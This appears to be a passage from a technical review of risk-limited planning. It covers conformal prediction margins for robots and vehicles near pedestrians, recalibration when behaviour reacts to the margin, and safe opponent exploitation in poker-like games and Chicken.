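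In a second test, a simulated car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians and violated its safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. The target was at most 5, but this test doesn't fully match the theory. Lindemann and colleagues had too few recordings to calibrate for all 60 steps, so they divided the 5% allowed failure rate by 30 instead of 60, which only guarantees a failure rate of at most 10% for the full drive. They also used the smallest of several similar margins, and let the planner violate a margin if it couldn't find a path otherwise.

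*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner choose how much confidence to require at each point. The confidence at a point is the share of prediction errors in the calibration data that are smaller than the point's distance from the nearest predicted obstacle. The planner can accept lower confidence where waiting would take too long, but the risks add up along the path, so twenty points at 99% each give a guarantee of only 80% overall.

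Fisac and colleagues' planner would put the total risk of a path with 20 moments, each with a 1% risk, at 1%, because it uses only the riskiest moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on the drone replanning as new observations arrive. If the 1% estimates are correct, the true risk for the whole path is between 1% and 20%, depending on how much the risks at different moments overlap.

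### Adjusting the margin during a run

People's behaviour may differ from the calibration runs, and Liang and colleagues point out that exchangeability rarely holds in deployment. The robot can instead correct the margin as it goes. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, describe a system built around the rule

new margin = old margin + η × (miss − δ),

where miss is 1 if the latest error was larger than the margin and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With δ at 5%, a miss widens the margin by 0.95η and a success narrows it by 0.05η, so the margin stays level on average when there are 19 successes for every miss. CoCoNav also widens the margin sharply if misses build up.

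This rule doesn't need exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run share of misses. The guarantee allows that share to exceed δ by an amount that shrinks slowly, roughly halving when the number of steps is squared. The guarantee doesn't cover moments when the system loses track of a person or finds no path that passes its safety check.

Margins can also grow so large that the robot can't get through. In one simulation, eight people walked towards a robot in an area 10 metres square. A planner that treated an earlier kind of adaptive conformal margin as a strict limit took 102 seconds on average and never reached its goal within the time allowed. CoCoNav took 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of runs. Its planner may propose a path that enters the margin, but a second step checks the path and looks for a safer manoeuvre if the path fails. If no manoeuvre passes, the robot brakes.

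Guo and colleagues ran CoCoNav ten times in each of nine combinations of crowd size and direction. In each combination, it reached the goal in at least 80% of runs and had collisions in at most 10%. But in a separate comparison, it had collisions in 20% of runs, compared with 10% for the planner with oversized margins. The evidence that it saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is safer. They also ran it on a four-legged robot, but give no success or collision rates for that test.

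*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* instead trains a model to predict the margin each situation needs, so the robot is more careful when a person's behaviour is harder to predict. Because a robot's current state depends on its earlier actions, the data are not exchangeable, so the calibration gives past data different weights. The method aims for a guarantee at each time step, which a long-run average can't provide.

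### When a pedestrian turns back

Suppose 3% of pedestrians turn back halfway across a room, and the predictor misjudges their positions by 2 metres. A conformal margin of 0.6 metres can be too small for every one of them and still meet its target error rate of 5%. A robot that infers β also cannot predict the turn, but it widens its forecast after the first backward step. Whether that is soon enough depends on how close the person already is and how fast the robot can move away.

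The robot's 1% limit is also only as reliable as its model. If events given a 1% chance happen 4% of the time, updating β may not correct the error, but calibration runs could reveal it.

| Method | What it promises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred β | A collision risk of at most 1% at each moment, according to the model | The model's probabilities are wrong, or the first surprising step comes too close |
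| Reachable region | No collision if the robot stays outside the region and the other driver stays within the permitted actions | The driver does something outside the range |
| Fixed conformal margin | A chosen failure rate, averaged over cases like the calibration runs | Failures fall on one group, or conditions change |
| Adjusted conformal margin | A long-run share of misses close to the target | Several misses happen before the margin catches up |

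A modeller can calibrate a margin that changes with the forecast. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a score that divides each error by the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty. If the 95th smallest of 99 such scores is 2, the margin is twice the estimated uncertainty, or 0.4 metres when the estimate is 0.2 metres and 2 metres when it is 1 metre. If the estimate came from inferred β, the margin would grow after a surprising step and still have a 95% guarantee on average. But it would be too small for the first surprising step of someone who had walked predictably until then.

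## When a margin changes the behaviour it was measured on

A conformal margin can change the behaviour it was calibrated on. Suppose engineers record pedestrians while a car passes close to them. People swerve away, the car's predictor fails to predict the swerves, and the large errors lead the engineers to set a wide margin. Once the car keeps that distance, people walk straight on and the recorded errors no longer apply. If the engineers recalibrate on this calmer behaviour, the margin shrinks, the car comes close again and people resume swerving.

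This interaction-driven shift needs no deception, because each pedestrian simply reacts to the car in front of them.

### Forecasts that fit the behaviour they cause

Modellers usually retrain on newer data when their predictions become outdated, but using the retrained model may change the behaviour again. In Perdomo and colleagues' performative prediction framework, the retraining ends if it reaches a performatively stable point, where the model is the best fit to the behaviour that its own use produces.

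In an example adapted from theirs, a car estimates the chance f that a pedestrian at the kerb will wait, and drives more firmly when f is higher. Firm driving makes people likelier to wait, so the true chance is

p = 0.7 + 0.2 × (f − 0.5).

If the car starts with a forecast f of 70%, 74% of people wait. If it then uses 74% as its forecast, 74.8% wait. Further retraining brings both the forecast and the share who wait to 75%.

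The stable forecast isn't the most accurate one. If the car forecast that 83% of people would wait, about 77% would. The forecast would be too high, but its mean squared error would be 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, because firmer driving makes people more predictable. Perdomo calls the forecast with the lowest error the performative optimum. It corresponds to the leader's best strategy in a Stackelberg game, if the leader cares only about accuracy. Gaining accuracy by intimidating pedestrians doesn't make the car safer.

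Some responses have no stable point. Suppose every driver takes a road unless an app puts the chance of a jam there at 50% or more. The road then jams whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays clear otherwise. If the app bases each forecast only on the latest outcome, its forecast alternates between 0% and 100% and is wrong every time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, retraining converges to a unique stable point if behaviour responds weakly enough to the model. The response is weak enough if the product of two quantities is below one: how far behaviour shifts when the model changes, and how far the best-fitting model moves when behaviour shifts. Otherwise, retraining may never settle. Retraining can also settle on a poor model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it converges to the one with the highest loss.

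### Why the product has to be below one

The same condition applies to margins. Suppose pedestrians swerve less when the car keeps further away, so the margin that the data call for falls as the current margin r grows. With a mild reaction, the next calibration gives 1.8 − 0.5r metres. With a strong one, it gives 3 − 1.5r. In both cases, a margin of 1.2 metres would produce exactly the behaviour that justifies it. But suppose the car starts at 1 metre and adopts each new calibration in full:

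| Round | Margin with a mild reaction (metres) | Margin with a strong reaction (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.21 | 2.72 |

With the mild reaction, each correction is half as large as the last, and the margin closes in on 1.2 metres. With the strong reaction, each correction is one and a half times as large as the last, so the margin swings further away from 1.2 metres.

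In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) prove a general condition under which the margin settles after repeated recalibration. The condition depends on two sensitivities. The first is the most that other agents' behaviour can shift per metre of change in the margin, and the second is the most that the calibrated margin can move per unit of shift in behaviour. Each change in the margin is therefore at most the previous change multiplied by the product of the two sensitivities. If that product is below one, the changes shrink towards zero and the margin settles.

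The modeller can also move only part of the way to each new calibration. Moving halfway in the strong case gives 1.25, then 1.19, then 1.20 metres. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes a similar remedy, which is to slow retraining to prevent large jumps. But partial steps only help if the margin overshoots. Suppose people wander more when the car gives them more room, so that the next calibration is 1.5r − 0.6. A margin of 1.2 metres still leads to a calibration of 1.2 metres, but a margin that starts at 1.3 metres grows without limit, and moving halfway only slows the growth.

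### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit turn this into a procedure in which the vehicle starts without a margin, collects runs, calibrates a new margin from them, moves most of the way to it, and repeats until the changes are small. They tested it on simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths and replan as they go. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, while all three did in the three-vehicle test. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

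The repeated method used four rounds of 250 runs, and the single calibration it was compared with used 1,000 runs. A miss means that a vehicle's true position fell outside the predicted region. The permitted miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses | Successes | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
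| No margin | 43% | – | 57% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with the predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

The single calibration gave far too large a margin with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, the margin was too small and missed four times as often as permitted. A modeller therefore can't assume that ignoring reactions errs on the side of caution.

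Repeated calibration corrected most of both errors, although with three vehicles it still missed slightly too often unless the predictor was also retrained. But the rounds before the margin settles can be dangerous. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, there were no collisions after the first calibration, but the second shrank the margin, and vehicles collided in 6.5% of runs. By the fourth round, the rate was down to 0.5%. The safety guarantee covers only the behaviour at the end of the process.

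It can also be hard to tell when the process has ended. With three vehicles, the margins met the stopping rule after four rounds. When Binny and Dixit kept going without retraining the predictor, the margins began to change again, and the swings were wider with less smoothing. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable.

### An allowance for each change of plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee in every round. Their car starts with a radius large enough to be safe under its first plan. It follows that plan many times, measures the errors and calibrates a radius q. Before it adopts a new plan, it adds an allowance for how people might react to the change:

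new radius ≥ q + β × (change of plan).

The size of a change of plan is the largest difference between the car's controls, such as its speed, under the old and new plans at any moment of the trip. The sensitivity constant β limits how far anyone's path can move per unit of that change.

The rule is circular, because the new plan depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle with a second constant, which limits how much the plan changes for each metre of change in the radius. The product of the two, κ, is the most that people's paths can move for each metre of change in the radius. The smallest radius that satisfies the rule is then

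- (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is at most the current radius r
- (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is larger than r.

Suppose the current radius is 2 metres, κ is 0.5 and the calibration gives 0.8 metres. If the car cut its radius straight to 0.8 metres, people's paths could move by up to 0.6 metres, and the errors could reach 1.4 metres. The formula gives a radius of 1.2 metres instead. This smaller cut could move people's paths by up to 0.4 metres, so the errors could reach 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 metres, which the new radius covers.

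If the next calibration gives 1.5 metres, the radius has to grow to 1.8 metres, because people may also react to the increase. With κ at 0.9, it would have to grow to 4.2 metres. If κ is 1 or more, every added metre could make another metre necessary, so no finite radius is certain to be enough.

In their tests, each round guarantees that at least 90% of trips will stay safe, with 95% confidence in the calibration data. This confidence requires a larger radius than the basic conformal rule gives. With 1,000 runs, the method uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. It needs at least 150 runs a round to produce any radius. The 5% chance of misleading data applies to each round separately, so a modeller who recalibrates twenty times could expect up to one invalid radius.

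Convergence requires a stronger condition than safety. The distance from the settled radius shrinks each round, apart from sampling error, if the factor 2κ / (1 − κ) is below one, which means κ must be below 1/3. The limit is this low because the formula for growth overshoots. While the radius is only shrinking, the factor is 2κ / (1 + κ), which is below one for any κ below 1.

### Two simulated tests of the allowance

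In the first test by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated pedestrian moves away from a car, more strongly the closer it comes. The test deliberately uses a predictor that ignores this reaction. The car has to keep a distance of 0.8 metres plus the radius from the pedestrian. With the allowance, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and the pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate. Without the allowance, coverage (the share of trips in which the pedestrian stayed within the radius) fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered as the radius settled. Methods that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54 metres, and their coverage also fell almost to zero.

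In the second test, a drone flew among five others in a simulator, with κ set to 0.6. The first calibration gave a radius of 1.31 metres, but the allowance meant the radius fell only from 8 metres to 3.82. By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 metre, and the drone's score for progress towards its goal had risen from 1.6 to 2.7. The radius settled even though κ was nearly twice the limit for proven convergence, but this is less surprising because the radius was mostly shrinking.

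No collisions occurred under any method, so this test can't show that the allowance prevents them. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues think this kept the drones' reactions to the change of plan small.

### The limit on reactions is itself a response model

Both remedies depend on a limit to how strongly others react. That limit is simpler than a full response model because it is one number instead of a probability for every action, but the modeller still has to obtain it.

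Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive β by adding up reactions over the trip. Leaving out direct reactions to the car's controls, their formula is

β = b × A × (1 + c + c² + … + c^(T−1)).

Here A is the most the car's position can change per unit change in its plan, and T is the number of time steps. The pedestrian's next position changes by at most b metres for each metre of change in the car's position, and by at most c metres for each metre of change in the pedestrian's current position.

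Suppose a trip lasts five seconds and is divided into 50 steps. A change of 1 metre a second in the car's speed can then move the car by 5 metres. Suppose also that the pedestrian's velocity changes by up to 1 metre a second for each metre that either of them moves, so b is 0.1 and c is 1.1. The formula then gives a β of about 580 metres, much farther than anyone could walk in five seconds. For a trip half as long, it gives about 25 metres. The bound is valid in both cases, but a car that used it could hardly ever change its plan.

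Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too cautious, and suggest estimating the constants from data instead. The modeller tries a range of radii and takes the steepest change in behaviour between any two. With people, this would mean trying small radii before knowing whether they are safe.

The estimate can also miss a sudden change in behaviour. A pedestrian may wait for a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour but cross in front of one travelling at 29. A tiny change in the car's plan then changes the pedestrian's path by the width of the street, so any realistic β is too small. The modeller can detect this by checking whether people stayed within the new radius, but only after the car has used it.

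Binny and Dixit face the same difficulty. They justify their limit on reactions by noting that a planner's best route changes gradually if its constraints vary smoothly, but a pedestrian need not plan like that. They also argue that, under mild assumptions, the calibrated margin moves by no more than the behaviour does. This holds if everyone's error changes a little, but may fail if a few people's errors change a lot. Suppose 96% of pedestrians have an error of 0.5 metres and 4% have an error of 2 metres, so a margin of 0.5 metres covers the required 95%. If another 2% start turning back and their errors also rise to 2 metres, the average error rises by only 3 centimetres, but the margin has to increase to 2 metres.

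The limit on reactions is much easier to justify when the other agents are the modeller's own robots. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a similar allowance for six simulated drones that carry a load together. The margin covers errors in lifting force. Cherenson and Panagou calculate sensitivities of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones from the drones' known controls and assumed limits on the force errors. Every pair of simulated missions they compared stayed below these values. After five rounds of 500 missions, the light drones' margin had fallen from 1.5 newtons to 0.16, but the heavy drones' margin was still 1.48. The margins held in more than 96% of missions for both types, against a target of 90%.

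None of these experiments involved people, although Lu and colleagues saw people adjust to a real robot. The simulated pedestrian follows a formula that makes its reaction fade smoothly with distance, so it largely has the property the method assumes. Binny and Dixit name physical robots as the next step. A direct test of the assumption would vary a robot's margin at random and measure how much people's paths differ and whether some people change their minds about crossing.

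### Reweighting old data, and shifts with outside causes

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) avoids an allowance of this kind by reweighting the calibration data to match the new policy. Suppose a car drove briskly in 10% of its recorded encounters and now plans to do so in 40%. Each brisk encounter then counts four times as much as before, and each slow one two-thirds as much. This works if people react to brisk driving as they did in the record and if the record contains enough of it, so the method can't be used for a car that has never driven briskly.

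Behaviour can also shift for reasons unrelated to the modeller, such as denser traffic or poor visibility. These shifts are easier to handle because the modeller can measure the cause before choosing a margin. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a generative model on prediction errors recorded under different conditions. While driving, the car measures the current conditions, generates artificial errors to match and calibrates on those. It then adds an allowance for how the artificial errors differ from real ones.

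The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. The car estimated the conditions from how fast the others drifted sideways. The test covered ten sets of conditions, five of which were absent from the generative model's training data. When the car planned its route only once, at the start, calibration on a single fixed set of conditions led to frequent safety violations. Using artificial errors without the allowance also led to some violations. With the allowance, the car was almost always safe and the regions met their 90% target in all ten sets. Replanning along the way prevented many collisions even when the regions were too small.

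The sideways drift in this test did not depend on the margin the car then chose. If it had, the measurement would have been out of date as soon as the car acted on it. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

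## Limiting losses in games when the opponent model may be wrong

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a modeller does not need a limit on how the other agent reacts. Its maximin strategy guarantees an average payoff called the value of the game. The modeller can then decide how much of this guarantee to give up for the chance to profit from its model.

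### Exploitability

A strategy's exploitability is how much a perfectly informed opponent could gain against it beyond the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, because a player who chooses each move a third of the time breaks even against anyone. That strategy is also the equilibrium strategy, since equilibrium and maximin strategies are the same in two-player zero-sum games.

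Suppose the model predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then gains 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. But an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round, so the exploitability of always playing paper is 1.

One compromise is to play paper with probability w and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This gains 0.25w a round if the model is right and has an exploitability of w. With w at 0.1, the modeller gains 0.025 a round and risks losing up to 0.1.

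The modeller can raise its average gain without raising its worst-case loss. The mixture loses 0.1 a round to scissors but breaks even against paper. If the modeller also accepts a loss of 0.1 to paper, it can do better against rock, the move it expects most. Playing rock 33% of the time, paper 43% and scissors 23% gains 0.2 a round against rock and loses 0.1 to each of the other moves, for an average gain of 0.05 against the predicted opponent.

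| Exploitability | Gain from mixing in paper | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With the best strategy for each level of risk, a third of the risk is enough for two-thirds of the gain.

### A limit that changes with results

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Their modeller picks the ε-safe strategy that its model rates highest. A fixed ε has two drawbacks, because it holds back a good model and lets a bad one lose ε every round. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, therefore adjusts the limit after each round:

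new ε = old ε + allowance + (payoff − value of the game).

The payoff here is what the modeller's strategy would earn on average against the move the opponent made. In rock-paper-scissors, the allowance for round t is 1/t. The limit starts at 1, so the modeller can play anything. If it always plays paper and the opponent opens with scissors, the limit falls to 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. If the opponent opens with rock, the limit rises to 2.5, so the modeller can risk losing a few later rounds.

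The total expected loss cannot exceed the sum of the allowances, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm. That sum is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The modeller can still be behind at any moment.

McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Each program played 1,000 rounds against every other entrant, with and without the limit. The limit significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and significantly lowered none. The score of the weakest program, Peterbot, rose from −19,674 to 101, while that of the winner, Iocaine Powder, barely changed. The algorithm prevents large losses but can't turn a poor model into a winning one. It also interfered with a few successful models. For example, Knucklehead's average win over Peterbot fell from 803 to 279.

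McCracken and Bowling also tried Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts weight between the program's advice and random play according to past results. It helped many weak programs but significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones. They point out that Hedge can only mix the strategies it starts with, whereas their algorithm can choose any strategy within the limit.

### Trusting the model with probability p

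Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly is impractical in games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) finds it indirectly, by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can play freely otherwise. The modeller's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

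In the rock-paper-scissors example, by accepting the first 0.1 of exploitability, the modeller gains 0.05 if the opponent follows the model and loses 0.1 if the opponent plays freely. If p is the probability that the opponent follows the model, the risk is worth taking when 0.05p is more than 0.1(1 − p), so p must be above 2/3. Below that, the modeller plays the equilibrium strategy. Between 2/3 and 8/9, it plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time. Above 8/9, it always plays paper.

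Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy does better against the model than the restricted response without being more exploitable. Because p measures trust in the model and doesn't set a loss limit, the modeller has to solve the game for several values of p and measure how exploitable each resulting strategy is.

The test game was two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have a fixed size. The table shows winnings per hand in millibets (thousandths of the smaller bet). Both responses were designed to beat A60, a weak poker program, and not PsOpti4, a stronger one.

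| Strategy | Against A60 | Against PsOpti4 | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −442 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −17 | 78 |
| Approximate equilibrium | 93 | 36 | 56 |

The restricted response gave up nearly three-quarters of the winnings against A60 but avoided almost all of the losses to PsOpti4. Johanson and colleagues computed seven restricted responses, each against a different program, and this one was the most successful. Four of the seven averaged more than the equilibrium player over the eight opponents, and three averaged less. All of these strategies come from a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical, so their exploitability in the real game may differ.

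### Trusting the model where there are data

Using a single p means trusting every part of the model equally, even though a poker record may contain thousands of observations of an opponent's first decision and none of some later ones. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) reports that in tests with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made restricted responses both more exploitable and less profitable.

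Their data-biased response sets a separate level of trust for each decision point. In one version, the opponent must follow the model there with probability

n / (n + s),

where n is the number of observations at that point and s is a constant. With s at 1, the probability is 50% after one observation and 91% after ten. With no observations, the opponent is free to play as harmfully as possible.

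In Bayesian terms, this formula means that a data-biased response does best under the least favourable prior made of at most s imaginary observations at each decision point. That protects the modeller against a badly chosen prior, but it doesn't cap losses to an opponent who has changed strategy since the modeller collected the data.

Johanson and Bowling tried the method with 100 to a million observed games of an overly aggressive poker program. A version that raised the level of trust steadily over the first ten observations worked with every amount of data, although 100 or 1,000 games brought very little profit. Another version gave full trust after one observation and still overfitted.

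### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A modeller using these methods may still earn less than the value of the game. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a modeller can profit from some opponents without taking that risk. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

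The method depends on gifts, which are mistakes by the opponent that give the modeller more than the value of the game while it plays an equilibrium strategy. The modeller starts with an equilibrium strategy and tracks k, its total expected winnings above the value of the game. It can switch to a more profitable strategy once k is at least that strategy's exploitability. If the opponent then punishes the switch, k falls, but never below zero. The modeller's expected total is therefore at least what the equilibrium strategy guarantees, after any number of rounds and against any opponent. The rule is essentially Safe Policy Selection without the free allowance.

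In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rule never lets the modeller leave equilibrium. The equilibrium strategy breaks even against every opponent, including one who always plays rock, so there are no gifts. Suppose the game had a fourth move that loses 0.4 to each of the other three. If the opponent plays it once, k becomes 0.4. The modeller can then play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, which has an exploitability of 0.33. If the opponent answers with scissors, k drops to 0.07 and the modeller returns to equilibrium. If the opponent plays rock, k rises to 1.07, which is enough for the modeller to risk always playing paper.

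Counting gifts is harder in poker because a player can win through luck. When the opponent's cards are revealed at the end of a hand, the modeller assumes that the opponent would have played as harmfully as possible with any other cards. This keeps the modeller from counting a lucky deal as the opponent's mistake.

The rule also requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest games, such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with its roughly 10^161 decision points. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case value of the modeller's starting strategy. This guarantee is lower, but the modeller can still exploit mistakes without falling below it. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) adopts a similar standard, under which adapting to an opponent must not make the modeller more exploitable.

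### Checking the finished strategy

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) allow a fixed loss per hand and check every strategy against that limit before playing it. Their main test game is Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and two betting rounds.

The modeller first looks for deviations from equilibrium. It groups similar situations, such as holding a pair while facing a raise, and counts the opponent's actions in each group. Li and Huang test these counts with confidence sequences, which are wider than ordinary 95% confidence intervals but remain valid however often the modeller checks them. If it checked ordinary intervals after every hand, chance alone would eventually make an opponent playing the equilibrium appear to deviate from it. With confidence sequences, the chance of any false alarm during a whole match is at most 5%, under the method's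 assumptions about sampling.

The modeller accepts a deviation only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Otherwise it assumes equilibrium play. When it accepts a deviation, it models the smallest one the interval allows. Suppose an equilibrium player would fold 30% of the time in some group, and the opponent has folded 60% of the time, with an interval from 45% to 75%. The model raises the fold rate by 15 points, to 45%, rather than by the observed 30.

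Next, the modeller computes a restricted response to this cautious model, starting with a low p. It then searches the entire game for the most that any opponent could win against the strategy, which is the strategy's exploitability. If this is within the budget, the modeller plays the strategy unchanged. Otherwise it discards the strategy and keeps to a lower p. It repeats this at six points during an 800-hand match, raising p by at most two steps each time.

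A wrong model can't push the expected loss over the budget because the final check doesn't use the model. Suppose the modeller believes that the opponent folds too often, but the opponent calls too often. The modeller will bluff too much and lose money, but the expected loss will stay within the budget because the check covers every possible opponent. This holds even if the opponent knows the modeller's strategy and adapts to it. By contrast, the guarantee from Wang and colleagues can fail if their set of candidate models leaves out the true opponent.

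### Results in Leduc and Liar's Dice

Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted Leduc opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes and half deviated slightly at every decision. The budget was 0.15 chips a hand, and each player starts a hand by putting in one chip. The table shows the average gain over the last fifth of each match and the highest exploitability of any strategy played.

| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
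|---|---|---|
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Checked strategies (full method) | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Best response only after trial bets prove profitable | 0.034 | Not measured |

The fixed mixture in the second row used the same opponent model as the full method and earned slightly more, but an informed opponent could have won 2.04 chips a hand from it, nearly 14 times the budget. A best response can be extremely exploitable even when the model is close to equilibrium, and playing it in half the hands still leaves half of that risk.

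The full method gained 6.2 times as much as the strategy in the last row, which lost to three opponents because it kept making trial bets without gathering enough evidence to act. But the full method captured only about 18% of the available gain, and a fixed p of 0.5 did nearly as well without a budget check. On a subset of six opponents, a fixed p of 0.7 earned 0.235 with an exploitability of 0.248, almost the same as the full method with a budget of 0.30. The check therefore adds little profit for a given risk, but it lets the modeller know the risk before it plays, whereas a fixed p that is safe against one opponent may not be safe against another.

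In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game played here with one three-sided die per player, the method earned 0.181 per hand, compared with 0.031 for the trial-bet strategy. The fixed mixture exceeded the 0.05 budget by a factor of 4.4. In a version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three, the full method earned only 0.008 per hand, and the mixture exceeded its budget by a factor of ten.

Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands across the three games, against three kinds of adaptive opponent. One computed an exact best response whenever the modeller changed strategy. Another pretended to be weak, then attacked once the modeller had adapted. The third played at equilibrium for half the match before deviating. In every hand, the modeller's expected loss was within the calculated exploitability, with a tolerance of 0.005 chips for numerical error. In Leduc, the opponent that pretended to be weak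 won 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 when the modeller played without a budget.

The bound is a theorem, so the audit mainly tests whether the program does what the proof requires. In Liar's Dice, the tolerance was larger than the highest calculated exploitability, 0.003, so the audit tests that figure only loosely, though it still tests the budget well.

### The cost of waiting for confirmation

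The method gains nothing from an opponent's mistake until it has confirmed the mistake. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. An 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 observations for each group of situations. With a detector tuned for longer matches, the modeller acted against 1 of the 12 slightly flawed Leduc opponents in 800 hands, 5 in 2,400 and 7 in 5,000. Two of those seven responses lost about 0.002 chips a hand, because a cautious model can still be wrong about where the profit is.

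The method may fail to exploit even a large mistake by an opponent if it occurs in a rare situation. Against three opponents with such mistakes in the five-rank game, a best response would have earned at least 1.30 chips a hand, but the full method earned nothing in 800 hands. Targeted probes like those Guo studied could provide more observations of these situations, though they would use up some of the permitted loss.

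### Large games and single losses

To check a strategy exactly, the modeller must go through the whole game. This takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc, which has 288 distinguishable situations for the players, but limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states. An approximate search for the opponent's best reply isn't a safe substitute, because it may miss the most damaging one. If the search finds a reply that wins 0.1 chips a hand, the exploitability is at least 0.1 but could be much higher. A valid check needs an upper limit on exploitability, and Li and Huang leave finding one to future work.

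*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) applies restricted responses to large games by looking only a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, each player chooses from a short list of complete strategies, and the opponent model can be one of them. In tests on poker and battleship, this method more than doubled the gain against opponents whose mistakes came after the moves covered by the search. But any protection depends on whether the list contains the replies that would hurt the modeller most.

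Like Guo's permitted loss, the budget limits only the average loss. A Leduc player whose strategy has an exploitability of 0.15 can still lose 13 chips in one hand. For the turning driver, a 0.1% chance of losing 100 is an average loss of 0.1, which would be within that budget, but the driver may not survive that loss when it happens. A modeller also can't reliably tell from its results that an opponent is exploiting it. Johanson and colleagues note that in limit hold'em, a player who is stronger by 10 millibets a hand would need over a million hands to be 95% sure of coming out ahead.

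Small average losses also add up. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule permits none. In principle, a modeller could combine the two by limiting the budget to the gifts it has received, but then it could not exploit opponents who give none.

### Games that are not zero-sum

All these guarantees rely on equilibrium play also being the safest. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) shows how this fails in the game of Chicken, where two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

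In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and gets −0.1 on average. But if the other driver always goes straight, the equilibrium strategy averages 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9. The maximin strategy, always swerving, is safer because it guarantees at least −1. However, a maximin strategy can be far too cautious, as with the driver who waits forever at the junction. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy may also do badly if the others are following a different equilibrium.

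Ganzfried proposes a compromise called safe equilibrium, in which the modeller assumes that the opponent tries to harm it with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. In Chicken, the most harmful move is to go straight, and the modeller should always swerve if the chance that the opponent goes straight is above 10%. It should therefore always swerve when ε is above 10%. When ε is below 10%, the opponent's self-interested play raises the total chance of going straight to exactly 10%, and the modeller can keep swerving 90% of the time.

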